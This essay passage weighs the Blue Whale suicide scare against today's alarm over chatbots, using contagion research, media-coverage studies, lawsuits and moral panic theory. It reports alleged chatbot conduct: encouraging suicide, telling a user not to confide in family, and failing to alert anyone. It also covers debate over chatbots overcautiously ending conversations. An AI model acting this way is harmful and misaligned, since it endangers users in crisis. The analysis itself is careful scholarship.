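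Independent researchers would then have to match the accounts to death records, which would require strict privacy protections and the cooperation of health authorities. The two groups would also have to stay on different versions long enough for a difference to appear, which is hard to justify once the new version is clearly safer. Such a study would show whether better replies save lives, but not how many of those people would have died without a chatbot, because everyone in it would be using one.

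## How coverage of suicide affects readers

Researchers have measured the effect of news reports on the number of suicides much better than the effect of chatbots. Suicide contagion is a rise in suicidal behaviour after exposure to a suicide or to reports of one. It is also called the Werther effect, after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide and reportedly inspired young men to imitate him. If coverage can have this effect, newspapers may have done harm by reporting the Blue Whale story, even though it was largely false, and reports of deaths attributed to chatbots could lead to more suicides.

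### How contagion works

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) gives three possible explanations for increases in suicide after media coverage: readers may identify with the person who died, frequent reports may make suicide seem an acceptable way to deal with trouble, and descriptions of the method may influence what a vulnerable reader does. Readers are especially likely to identify with someone who was widely admired or of their own age or gender, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* notes that increases in suicide tend to be proportional to the volume, duration and prominence of the coverage.

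A newspaper that leaves out the method of suicide removes only part of the risk, because a long and moving portrait of a lonely teenager might still lead other lonely teenagers to identify with the one who died.

Coverage can also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to take his own life when others talk him out of it. In 2017, the rapper Logic released a song about someone who comes close to suicide, gets help and survives (Nieman Lab's *Stories of resilience may be linked to lower suicide rates* (2022)). Its title was the phone number of the American crisis line. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reports that calls to the line rose substantially. The increase shows that a story can change what people in distress do, though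 it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people died.

### How large the effect is

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined 14 studies of suicides after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) over a typical follow-up of four weeks. When reports gave the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The second result is good evidence that the coverage itself had an effect, because a general rise in distress would not be expected to increase suicides by the reported method more than suicides by other methods.

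The true average may be somewhat below 13%. Suspiciously few of the published studies found small or uncertain effects, which suggests that some researchers who found no effect did not publish. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the same person, the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. Including only the best of those three lowered the estimate to 10%.

But the people whose deaths the press blamed on Blue Whale or a chatbot were not celebrities. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear association between suicide reporting in general and the number of suicides. Their estimate was a 0.2% rise in suicides per additional article, with a confidence interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise.

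This result is less reassuring than it looks, because it is the effect per article. If the effects of separate articles multiply, the result is consistent with 50 extra articles causing anything from 14% fewer suicides to 49% more. The five studies behind the estimate also included both sensational and hopeful stories, whose effects might cancel out. The meta-analysis covered whole populations, so it could easily miss an effect on teenagers, who seem to be more susceptible than adults.

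### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

A media effect can also shrink when researchers account for existing trends. In spring 2017 Netflix released the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a high-school girl's suicide and the classmates she blames for it. Bridge and colleagues compared the monthly number of American suicides with a forecast based on earlier years. They found an increase among boys aged 10 to 17 that lasted for the rest of the year, but none among girls.

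*Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) gives two reasons to doubt that the series increased suicides. First, if viewers imitate people they identify with, a story about a girl should affect girls more. Second, the suicide rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, continuing an increase that began in 2008. The forecast was nearly flat, so this rise counted as an effect of the series. In a hypothetical example, if suicides were going to rise from 100 a month to 120 anyway, using a flat forecast of 100 would wrongly attribute 20 deaths a month to the series.

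Romer adjusted the figures for the long-term trend and for the tendency of neighbouring months to be similar. The increase among boys in April remained, but an equally large one had occurred in March, before the series came out. The effect in later months disappeared. Among girls, he found a rise only in April, which was less than half the size of the boys' and not statistically significant. He still considers the girls' rise the more convincing sign of contagion, because it fits the series' story and no rise preceded it.

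The reanalysis does not show that the series was harmless. Whatever raised the number in March may have stopped, and the series may have caused the rise in April. Monthly figures can't settle this, so Romer asks for weekly ones. Opposite effects on different viewers may also not show up in an average. In a study of the second season, Romer and others found that some vulnerable viewers who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than people who hadn't watched it, while those who stopped partway did worse. Viewers chose whether to stop, so distress may have been a reason for stopping as well as a result of watching.

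### What the Blue Whale videos contained

The most detailed study of what social media users said about Blue Whale is Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues' *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* (2020). They searched YouTube for "blue whale challenge" and took the first 60 relevant videos in English or with English subtitles, about 12 hours in all. They also collected 1,112 of the top comments on those videos and 150 Twitter posts. Two researchers sorted this material by theme.

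Most people who posted about the game opposed it. Some 83% of the videos and 69% of the Twitter posts tried to raise awareness or discourage people from taking part. The comments were harsher, and 48% criticised or mocked the game or its supposed players. Another 16% of comments described the experiences of people the commenter knew or asked how to play, including one from a commenter who wanted the link.

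The researchers then checked each video against nine safe messaging guidelines from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, an American organisation. These are rules for talking about suicide in a way that lowers the risk of imitation.

| Guideline | Videos that broke it (of 60) |
| --- | --- |
| Mention effective treatments for mental health problems | 54 |
| Encourage people to seek help and tell them where to find it | 47 |
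| Avoid detailed descriptions of the person or the method | 45 |
| List warning signs, risk factors and protective factors | 43 |
| Avoid presenting suicide as common | 40 |
| Avoid glorifying suicide or people who died by it | 36 |
| Emphasise that suicide can be prevented | 30 |
| Avoid dwelling on the dead person's life | 30 |
| Avoid presenting suicide as inexplicable or as the result of stress alone | 20 |

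Khasawneh and colleagues conclude that most of the videos broke at least half of the guidelines, but their totals are slightly inconsistent. They report that 22 videos broke at least six guidelines, 30 broke three to five, and eight broke two or fewer. Every video followed at least one guideline, and one followed all nine. These groups therefore allow for at most 340 violations, but the counts in the table add up to 345. The exact figures are a little unreliable, though small corrections would not change the general picture.

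Videos meant to warn people often contained the riskiest material. Many showed photographs of self-injury, interviews with bereaved parents, or the names of the groups, which a curious teenager could search for. Forty videos presented suicide as common, typically by giving the number of deaths and the countries affected. Repeating the unsupported count of 130 deaths suggested to young viewers that many people like them had already killed themselves.

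The study did not measure effects on viewers, such as whether anyone felt worse, harmed themselves or looked for a curator after watching. The guidelines are also an imperfect measure of risk, because failing to mention treatment counts the same as describing a method in detail. YouTube age-restricted only five of the videos, so most were open to teenagers, but the researchers had no information about who watched them.

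The paper also takes parts of the story for granted, though it acknowledges that there is insufficient evidence that the challenge existed. It suggests that videos by actual participants were hard to find because the challenge encouraged players to keep their self-harm secret. A simpler explanation is that there were very few participants.

### How a false story can produce real imitators

News stories about a game can teach people how to play it, even if nobody is playing it yet. The Blue Whale reports listed the tasks, gave readers a name to search for, and created the impression that thousands of others were taking part. An unhappy teenager could also see how much sympathy and attention the supposed victims received. Some readers then looked for a curator, and others, including the children the Moscow folklorists met, pretended to be one.

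A fictional event can also cause contagion. Romer describes a British study that found hospital admissions for one kind of self-harm rose after a character in a television drama did it. Viewers presumably knew the character was fictional, whereas readers of the Blue Whale story were told the deaths were real, which might well make imitation more likely.

Evidence that the game did not exist before the coverage does not show that the coverage was harmless to readers. If anything, it makes the coverage harder to defend, because a warning can save more people than it harms only if the danger is real. This argument is weaker for coverage from 2017, because by then a few curators were contacting children and some warnings may have protected someone.

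The 60 videos had 47 million views in total, so even a rare effect could matter. If one view in a million had led somebody to try a task (an invented rate), the videos would have produced about 47 imitators. Journalists who found these people could then have reported their cases as proof that the game was spreading.

But there is no good evidence that the coverage caused a particular death either. A critic who says that newspapers killed children with the Blue Whale story is making a contribution claim, which needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that the game killed them.

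### How the press covers deaths linked to chatbots

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis after using a chatbot. They did not try to verify the events.

Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Of the 61 articles whose main explanation the researchers could classify, 45 attributed what happened to the chatbot's behaviour. The wording was often cautious, with 33 of the 61 using "alleged" and only five using "caused". But a reader who sees "alleged" next to a single explanation may still believe it.

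Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of these articles, and police or medical records in one. Articles based on logs were slightly less likely to say that the chatbot had caused the outcome (one of 34, compared with four of the other 27). This may be because reporters who had read a log were more cautious. It may also be because many logs become public through lawsuits, and lawyers advise newspapers to write "alleged".

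About 75% of the articles gave no information about where to get help, which is poor but not unusual. Luce (2020), writing on a Bournemouth University blog about suicide coverage in general, reports that 60% of stories had no helpline information and 61% implied or emphasised a reason for the death. Carmichael and Whitley (2019), in *Media coverage of Robin Williams’ suicide in the United States*, found that 89% of 63 newspaper articles did not say where to get help and 46% described the method. These studies used different samples and rules, so small differences between them mean little. Journalists were reducing suicides to one cause long before chatbots, so they would probably do the same with suicides linked to chatbots, whether or not the chatbot was to blame.

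The study by Chung and colleagues has several weaknesses. The search was meant to go back to November 2022, but all the articles date from between September 2025 and January 2026, so the sample leaves out the first reports about the Belgian man known as Pierre and about Megan Garcia's lawsuit. The researchers coded eight headlines as having a "moral panic" tone, but a headline can't show whether a reaction is out of proportion to the harm. They also treat the consistency of the stories as a sign of a credible risk. Consistency would be stronger evidence if the stories had separate origins, but nearly all the articles for which the researchers recorded the type of legal action mentioned a lawsuit, and a few law firms had filed many of the suits.

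The study's abstract also makes it easy to overcount deaths. It gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the study included only 36 cases. The 61 must therefore be articles, and several of them may describe the same death. Someone quoting the abstract could report 35 suicides in good faith.

Research papers can also present allegations as facts. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* states that adolescents "have been induced to die by suicide through conversations with AI", but supports this with only one case, clearly that of Garcia's son. It presents the chatbot's encouragement as established, although no court had tested the allegation. It also says that he began talking to the chatbot frequently in October 2024, the month his mother sued over his death, and wrongly credits the Belgian man's chatbot, "Eliza", to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a program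 of the same name in the 1960s. A later researcher who cites this paper will seem to have a scientific source for an allegation from a lawsuit.

### What reporters should print from a chat log

Current guidance for journalists was not written with chat logs in mind. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide*, published in June 2026 by the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, does not mention chatbots. It advises journalists to leave out methods, avoid speculating about the "trigger" for a suicide, and avoid quoting suicide notes "or similar messages". Guidelines from the WHO and the International Association for Suicide Prevention also advise against reporting the details of a note or attributing a suicide to a single factor.

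A chat log can resemble a suicide note, since it may contain the last things a person wrote. Reporters who followed the advice strictly might print nothing from it. But part of the log is a commercial product's output, which the public has a strong interest in knowing. "The chatbot encouraged him" could mean anything from clumsy sympathy to advice to hide a plan from his parents, and readers can't judge the claim about the chatbot's conduct without seeing some of the words. Published excerpts can also alert other parents and put pressure on companies. Of the 60 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded a company's response, 27 reported that the company had announced safety updates, though some companies might have made these changes anyway.

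Publishing a chat log also carries risks. The log can contain practical detail about a method. It can also contain fluent arguments for dying that the chatbot tailored to a person in despair, and these may appeal to a reader in the same state. Readers may identify with the person who wrote the messages, especially since a great many now confide in the same chatbots. An article that explains exactly how someone got round a chatbot's refusals creates a newer danger, because another user could copy the technique.

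Reporters can avoid most of the risk while keeping most of the benefit. A chatbot's reply telling someone not to confide in their family can be important evidence, and it needn't mention a method. The person's farewell adds much less to the case against the company and is more likely to affect a vulnerable reader. If the chatbot also recommended a crisis line, the article should say so, both for fairness and because it tells readers that help exists. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, describes the task as balancing accuracy against accountability for consequences. These goals conflict less than they seem to here, because mentioning a person's illness, earlier attempts and other troubles makes an article more accurate and probably safer.

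Reporters can criticise a chatbot's conduct without attributing a death to a single cause. Techdirt's opinion piece *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* objects to stories that say "Chatbot X caused Person Y to die", because suicide is too complex for that explanation. But this complexity is no reason to play down what the chatbot wrote. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* says that chatbots have encouraged suicide in some cases. This claim is about the chatbots' conduct, so it is consistent with the charity's advice to journalists not to speculate about triggers.

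Guidelines on reporting suicide seem to change what journalists write. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries, most of which compared reporting before and after guidelines came out. The share of stories that left out the method rose by about a third, while the share that avoided a single-cause explanation rose by only 16%. Reporters may find it easier to leave out a detail than to give up the explanation their story is based on. Only three of the studies looked at the number of suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about whether the guidelines save lives.

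## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Blue Whale meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic fairly well. The alarm over chatbots clearly meets the criterion of concern. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. The alarm also partly meets the criteria of hostility and consensus. The other two criteria, disproportion and volatility, matter most because they help distinguish a panic from a justified alarm. It is not yet clear whether the alarm over chatbots meets either of them.

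| Criterion | Blue Whale | Chatbots and suicide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | Yes. Russian media carried an average of 271 publications a day from February 2017 | Yes. Nine states are suing OpenAI, and legislators have introduced around 100 bills |
| Hostility | Yes, towards curators and later towards supposed foreign "puppet masters" | Partly. Critics attack named companies, which can answer |
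| Consensus | Mostly. An opposition newspaper, state television, politicians and schools repeated the story, though some journalists objected at once | Partly. Politicians of both American parties want restrictions, but companies, free-speech groups and some writers disagree |
| Disproportion | Yes. Reports gave 130 deaths, and nobody has verified any of them | Unknown, because nobody has measured the effect on suicides |
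| Volatility | Mostly. The first wave faded within weeks and a bigger one followed nine months later | Not so far. The alarm has grown since 2023 |

Cohen also asked why some shocking stories never grow into full moral panics. One of his examples is the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom white youths stabbed in London in 1993. Public anger turned on the police, who had failed to bring the suspects to trial. But the police were unsuitable folk devils because they had the power to deny or play down the accusations. A suitable enemy, in Cohen's words, is "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power". The curator, who had no name and no lawyer, fitted this description, but OpenAI does not.

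Garland thinks such resistance has become more common since the 1960s. The targets of a campaign can now answer back, so moral panics sometimes turn into culture wars between rival camps. The argument about chatbots looks more like a culture war than Blue Whale did. That doesn't show whether the accusations are true, because a company can hire lawyers whether or not it is at fault.

### Disproportion

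A critic who calls a reaction disproportionate has to measure the harm and then decide how much reaction it deserves. Waddington (1995) argues in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, that sociologists had no criteria for that decision. The article criticises Stuart Hall and colleagues, who had described British alarm about street robbery in the early 1970s as a moral panic. Waddington argues that without such criteria, nobody can tell a moral panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem.

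Waddington also accuses Hall and colleagues of confusing the rate of change in the crime figures with the size of the increase. If robberies rise from 100 to 200 and then to 350, the growth rate falls from 100% to 75%, but the increase rises from 100 to 150. A sociologist who looks only at the percentages could conclude that the public is growing more worried about a problem whose growth is slowing.

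Cohen accepts that statistics can't capture everything people find threatening about an event, but he thinks some exaggerations are obvious without precise measurement. If about 200 people a year made false asylum claims, a newspaper that described the country as "flooded" with them would be exaggerating by any standard.

The claims about Blue Whale were exaggerated, because 130 deaths were reported and none were verified. Whether claims about chatbots are also exaggerated depends on how many suicides chatbots cause, which nobody knows. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* notes that there is no reliable estimate of how often harms from AI occur or whether they are increasing. If ChatGPT raised suicides among its users by even 1%, or about 1,000 deaths a year, two dozen lawsuits would seem a mild response. If it had no effect, talk of a suicide epidemic caused by chatbots would be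 badly out of proportion.

Proportion is easier to judge one measure at a time. A lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of misleading parents about safety can be proportionate if ChatGPT regularly gives dangerous replies, even if it doesn't raise the number of suicides. A law that keeps all teenagers away from chatbots is harder to justify, because it would also remove whatever help the chatbots provide.

Sceptics can misjudge the harm too, even experienced ones. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, an author of several books on moral panics who had spent a decade debunking other scares, set out to show that alarm about child pornography on the internet was exaggerated. His research convinced him that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it.

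### Volatility

The alarm over chatbots has lasted more than three and a half years, since the first reports about the Belgian man known as Pierre. That makes it less volatile than the alarm over Blue Whale, but its duration is weak evidence that the danger is real. Lawsuits make news when families file them, when judges rule and when the parties settle, so coverage can continue for years without much new evidence about what chatbots do.

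Fading coverage wouldn't show that the alarm had been false. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds that worry about a technology usually subsides because a newer one arrives. Cohen's guesses about why panics end include boredom, changes in fashion, and campaigners who have raised too many false alarms. Newspapers might also lose interest because the companies had fixed the worst faults. Coverage of a justified alarm would then rise and fall as it does in a panic, and a historian couldn't tell the two apart from the number of articles alone.

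### What the two stories share

In both stories, bereaved parents did much of the early investigating. Sergey Pestov went through his daughter's VKontakte account, and Adam Raine's parents read his conversations with ChatGPT. Cohen describes how quickly such parents can become public authorities. Leah Betts was 18 when she died in 1995 after taking ecstasy. Her parents became "instant experts" on drugs, and disagreeing with them seemed insensitive. British newspapers were still quoting her father as an authority more than five years later.

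*Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do* (Jarvis, 2025) describes Matthew Raine's testimony to a Senate committee in September 2025 about the death of his son Adam. Raine knows things about Adam that no researcher could find out, and he has read the messages. But losing a child doesn't show a parent what would have happened without the chatbot. Tact can make this hard to say. Garland noticed that sociologists refused to call the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 a moral panic, although they admitted that it fitted the model in most respects. He suspects they thought the label was accurate but felt it would be wrong to use it while people were grieving. The same reluctance may have kept people from questioning Pestov's count.

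Both stories also rely on collections of cases with no strict rule for what belongs in them. The Human Line Project, which helped Moore and colleagues find people with harmful conversations, has a history rather like that of Pestov's organisation. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* reports that Etienne Brisson founded the project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson decided that collecting evidence of harm was the best way to compel regulation. His aim is reasonable, and his project gathers actual conversations, which Pestov's list did not, but people whom a chatbot helped have little reason to send theirs in.

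Single-cause stories are common in both cases, even in policy papers. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* states as fact that a Character.AI chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself", although this was only an allegation in a lawsuit. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* is more cautious and says the risks "are not yet well understood". But most readers will remember its examples better than this caveat. They include the Belgian man, the allegations against Character.AI, and a man who broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen.

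Finally, legislators acted before researchers had much evidence. Journalists helped create the pressure to act. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found calls for regulation in 51 of 60 news articles. California's governor signed a chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the law requires companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. Companies must also tell children that they are talking to an AI and suggest a break every three hours. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* objects that the law relies on two studies that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

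That objection is weaker than it looks, because a duty to respond properly to suicidal users depends mainly on the claim about how chatbots behave, and there is already decent evidence that they sometimes give dangerous replies. A federal bill that would keep minors away from AI companions altogether needs stronger evidence. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that chatbots "are encouraging suicide", according to the online magazine The Good Men Project. Even if some are, legislators would still need to know whether teenagers would be safer without any AI companions.

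### What is different about chatbots

Chatbots differ from Blue Whale in ways that mostly make the existence and conduct claims easier to test. Most obviously, they are products with known makers. Anyone can open ChatGPT and see how it replies to a message about suicide, whereas a folklorist spent nine months in Russian groups looking for a game that the members were also trying to find. Testing a chatbot this way can show whether it has a fault, but not whether a particular user encountered that fault or whether it contributed to a death.

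Even when a product clearly exists, it can be unclear who built it and who is responsible for it. Megan Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, and ABA Journal quotes a denial that Google ever had a role in designing or managing Character Technologies' model.

Preserved conversations are more useful, partly because they let outsiders challenge the usual reading of them. Many news reports quoted a line in which the Character.AI chatbot seemed to tell Sewell Setzer, Garcia's son, that his doubts were not a good reason to stay alive. Freethink points out that the same reply continued "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" Setzer later asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character told him to. Some people took "home" to mean death, but Freethink suggests it may have meant the fictional world of the role-play.

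Freethink is right that the full reply discourages suicide, and its reading of "home" is possible. But an innocent reading of the later exchange doesn't clear the company, because Setzer had already talked about suicide and a safer chatbot might have treated an ambiguous message from him as a warning. Freethink accepts that the chatbot failed to alert anyone and that a lawyer could argue this was negligent. Nobody could have had this argument about most of the deaths blamed on Blue Whale.

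Chatbot companies also publish figures about risk and change their safeguards. Meta said in August 2025 that its chatbots would stop discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers, and OpenAI announced alerts for parents a month later. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* says that OpenAI has consulted more than 170 mental health experts and that Anthropic uses software to detect users in crisis. The article criticises the comedian John Oliver, who called such changes "a tacit admission" that the products weren't ready for release.

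New safeguards slightly strengthen the conduct claim, since a company has less reason to change replies that were already good. But companies also respond to bad publicity. VKontakte blocked accounts during the Blue Whale scare, which was not evidence that the game had killed anyone. OpenAI's published estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent does not strengthen the rate claim.

The defendants also have a lot of money at stake. Löchner, a psychologist, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that these companies are interested in "maximizing usage" and not in their users' health. That motive makes careless design more plausible, but it isn't evidence of what a particular chatbot wrote. Money can also improve the evidence, because OpenAI can pay lawyers and experts to look for mistakes in a family's account, while nobody had a financial reason to spend months checking Pestov's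 130 cases. If a contribution claim survives that scrutiny at trial, it will deserve more confidence than anything in the original Blue Whale reports.

### The dispute over the label

Freethink expects an "AI moral panic" and recounts similar accusations from the past. In 1990 the band Judas Priest faced a lawsuit over supposed subliminal messages in its songs. Later suits blamed suicides on the computer game *EverQuest* and on Netflix's *13 Reasons Why*. These cases generally failed, because courts treated the works as protected speech or the plaintiffs couldn't show that the works had caused a death.

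This history is a good reason to doubt a parent's first explanation, but a poor guide to how chatbots behave, because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot writes its reply to one person, who may have just told it that they want to die. Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* makes this point as a joke. ChatGPT's alleged encouragement was in plain English, while a teenager in the 1980s who wanted to hear a hidden command to die had to find the right record and play it backwards.

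Freethink also recommends that people decide in advance what would convince them that AI does or doesn't harm children. It calls for testable hypotheses, decent samples, clinically validated measures and nontrivial effects. This is good advice, and campaigners against Blue Whale never followed anything like it. But an effect that looks trivial in a study could still mean many deaths among more than a billion users. The conduct claim doesn't need this kind of study.

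The sceptics have some support from clinicians. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, says that what he and his colleagues see there "seems very different" from press reports of "AI psychosis" (Harvard Gazette, *What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). Clinicians see patients whom no journalist would write about, so his account is useful evidence against relying on news stories. But it concerns psychosis, and clinicians would never see someone who told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts before dying.

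Some people who use the word "panic" still think chatbots can be dangerous. The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* argues that delusional people used to fixate on political pamphlets and now fixate on ChatGPT, but have the same illness. It calls the alarm over psychosis a panic but describes the risks to children as profound.

Critics of the companies worry more about the harm that waiting could do. After Babel, a newsletter by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, argues that parents, courts and legislators let social media companies experiment on children, and that the damage is now very hard to reverse. It urges people not to repeat this mistake with AI companions. The critics' best point is that a demand for proof can favour the company, because children keep using the product while researchers work. However, Freethink denies that social media causes poor mental health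 in young people. Neither proof that social media is harmful nor the failed case against Judas Priest would show whether chatbots are harmful.

Digital Citizens Alliance's *New technologies, same results* predicts that AI companies will "deny, deflect, and delay". They may well do so, but a company facing a false accusation would also deny it, so the test should be whether the company lets independent people check the records.

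*The Blue Whale game paradox, digital literacy and fake news* (Polizzi, 2017) recommended teaching parents and children to judge what they read online. This was a sensible response to Blue Whale, because much of the danger came from believing and repeating a false story. Even the BBC, which gave children tips on spotting fake news, had reported that the game was linked to suicides. With chatbots, the same advice can excuse the manufacturer. *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter to a medical journal by the Columbia University psychiatrist Jutla, makes that accusation in its title. A user who understands how ChatGPT works may be harder to mislead, but someone in a suicidal crisis is badly placed to correct its mistakes.

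### Denial and the cycle of panics

Cohen later became more interested in the opposite of a moral panic, which is a failure to react to something terrible. He distinguishes three kinds of denial:

- Literal denial: nothing happened.
- Interpretive denial: something happened, but it isn't what you think.
- Implicatory denial: what happened wasn't really bad, or there was a good excuse for it.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines has the form of what Cohen calls interpretive denial, since it accepts that the conversations took place but disputes what they mean. The Moscow folklorists' work has the same form. They found that something was happening on VKontakte but that the newspapers had misunderstood it, and they were right. Cohen's categories describe how someone rejects an accusation, so an investigator still has to check whether the accusation is true.

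Cohen wrote of encouraging "something like moral panics" about atrocities that the public ignores. Garland thinks "panic" is the wrong word because it implies an overreaction. He also notes that sociologists have terms for reacting too much and too little, but none for reacting appropriately. Anyone who calls the alarm over chatbots a panic must have some appropriate reaction in mind, and should say what it is.

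Orben has a different complaint, that moral panic theory helps to explain why people become frightened but leaves out much of what politicians and scientists do next. In her account, the public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians promise to act but leave researchers to find a solution. The researchers lack a theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again with very broad questions. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology attracts the public's attention and the cycle restarts.

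One of her examples is a 1941 paper by the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would prefer their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones.

Past panics are weak evidence that the fear of chatbots will look just as silly in 80 years. Lists of them leave out the warnings that proved correct, such as those about cigarettes, because nobody remembers those as panics. Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a seriously harmful technology, and that the present cycle would make it hard to notice. With her colleague Nathan Matias, she has since argued that research on digital harms, including those of AI, moves too slowly for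 governments to hold companies to account (University of Cambridge).

### Two kinds of mistake

People can raise a false alarm, or they can dismiss a real harm. If both mistakes have a known cost, a simple rule shows how much evidence is enough to act on:

act if p × D > (1 − p) × F

If dismissing a real harm would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability that the harm is real is above 10%.

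Parents who forwarded warnings about Blue Whale were in effect using this rule with F set at zero, which was a mistake because the warnings also gave imitators something to copy. Polizzi adds that such scares can lead to policies that restrict access to information in the name of safety.

For chatbots, F depends on what people do in response. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that laws such as California's follow "the same moral panic playbook" as earlier campaigns against social media. It draws on an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, who fear that companies facing lawsuits will send every unhappy user a crisis line number or end the conversation. They think some people will then feel ashamed or hopeless, and may go somewhere with less supervision. Miers and Yeh want companies protected from some liability so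 that they can develop better ways to help.

This is a serious argument, because many people who talk to chatbots about their troubles are lonely or anxious and not in immediate danger. Tests by Nepal and colleagues partly support it, since the chatbots were much quicker to recommend help than to ask what was stopping the user from getting it. But fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for this behavior, and a broad legal shield would protect careless companies as well as careful ones.

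A commenter on the Techdirt article replied that shops would immediately withdraw a physical product that occasionally convinced people to kill themselves. This comparison is too simple, since regulators allow some medicines with fatal side effects. But a drug company normally has to show first that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and no company seems to have shown that a general chatbot's benefits outweigh its risks for suicidal users.

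Dismissing a real harm could leave many people exposed to it, because so many use the same few products. If a design fault makes ChatGPT discourage users from confiding in their families, it can affect conversations in every country at once. Orben cites the British writer David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society depends on it too much to control it easily. Chatbots are partly an exception, since a company can change a model for all its users within days, though changing the habits of people who have come to confide in a chatbot is much harder.

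The rule also assumes that the response works. Even if everyone agreed that chatbots sometimes encourage suicide, a law requiring them to end all conversations about suicide could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Orben thinks the precautionary principle, which would restrict a technology until its makers show that it is harmless, gives too little weight to benefits, but that waiting for complete evidence means acting too late. She suggests making decisions early, monitoring them continuously and correcting them when they do harm. Under this approach, a state with such a law would have to find out how many of the affected users contacted a crisis line, how many opened another chatbot, and how many attempted suicide.
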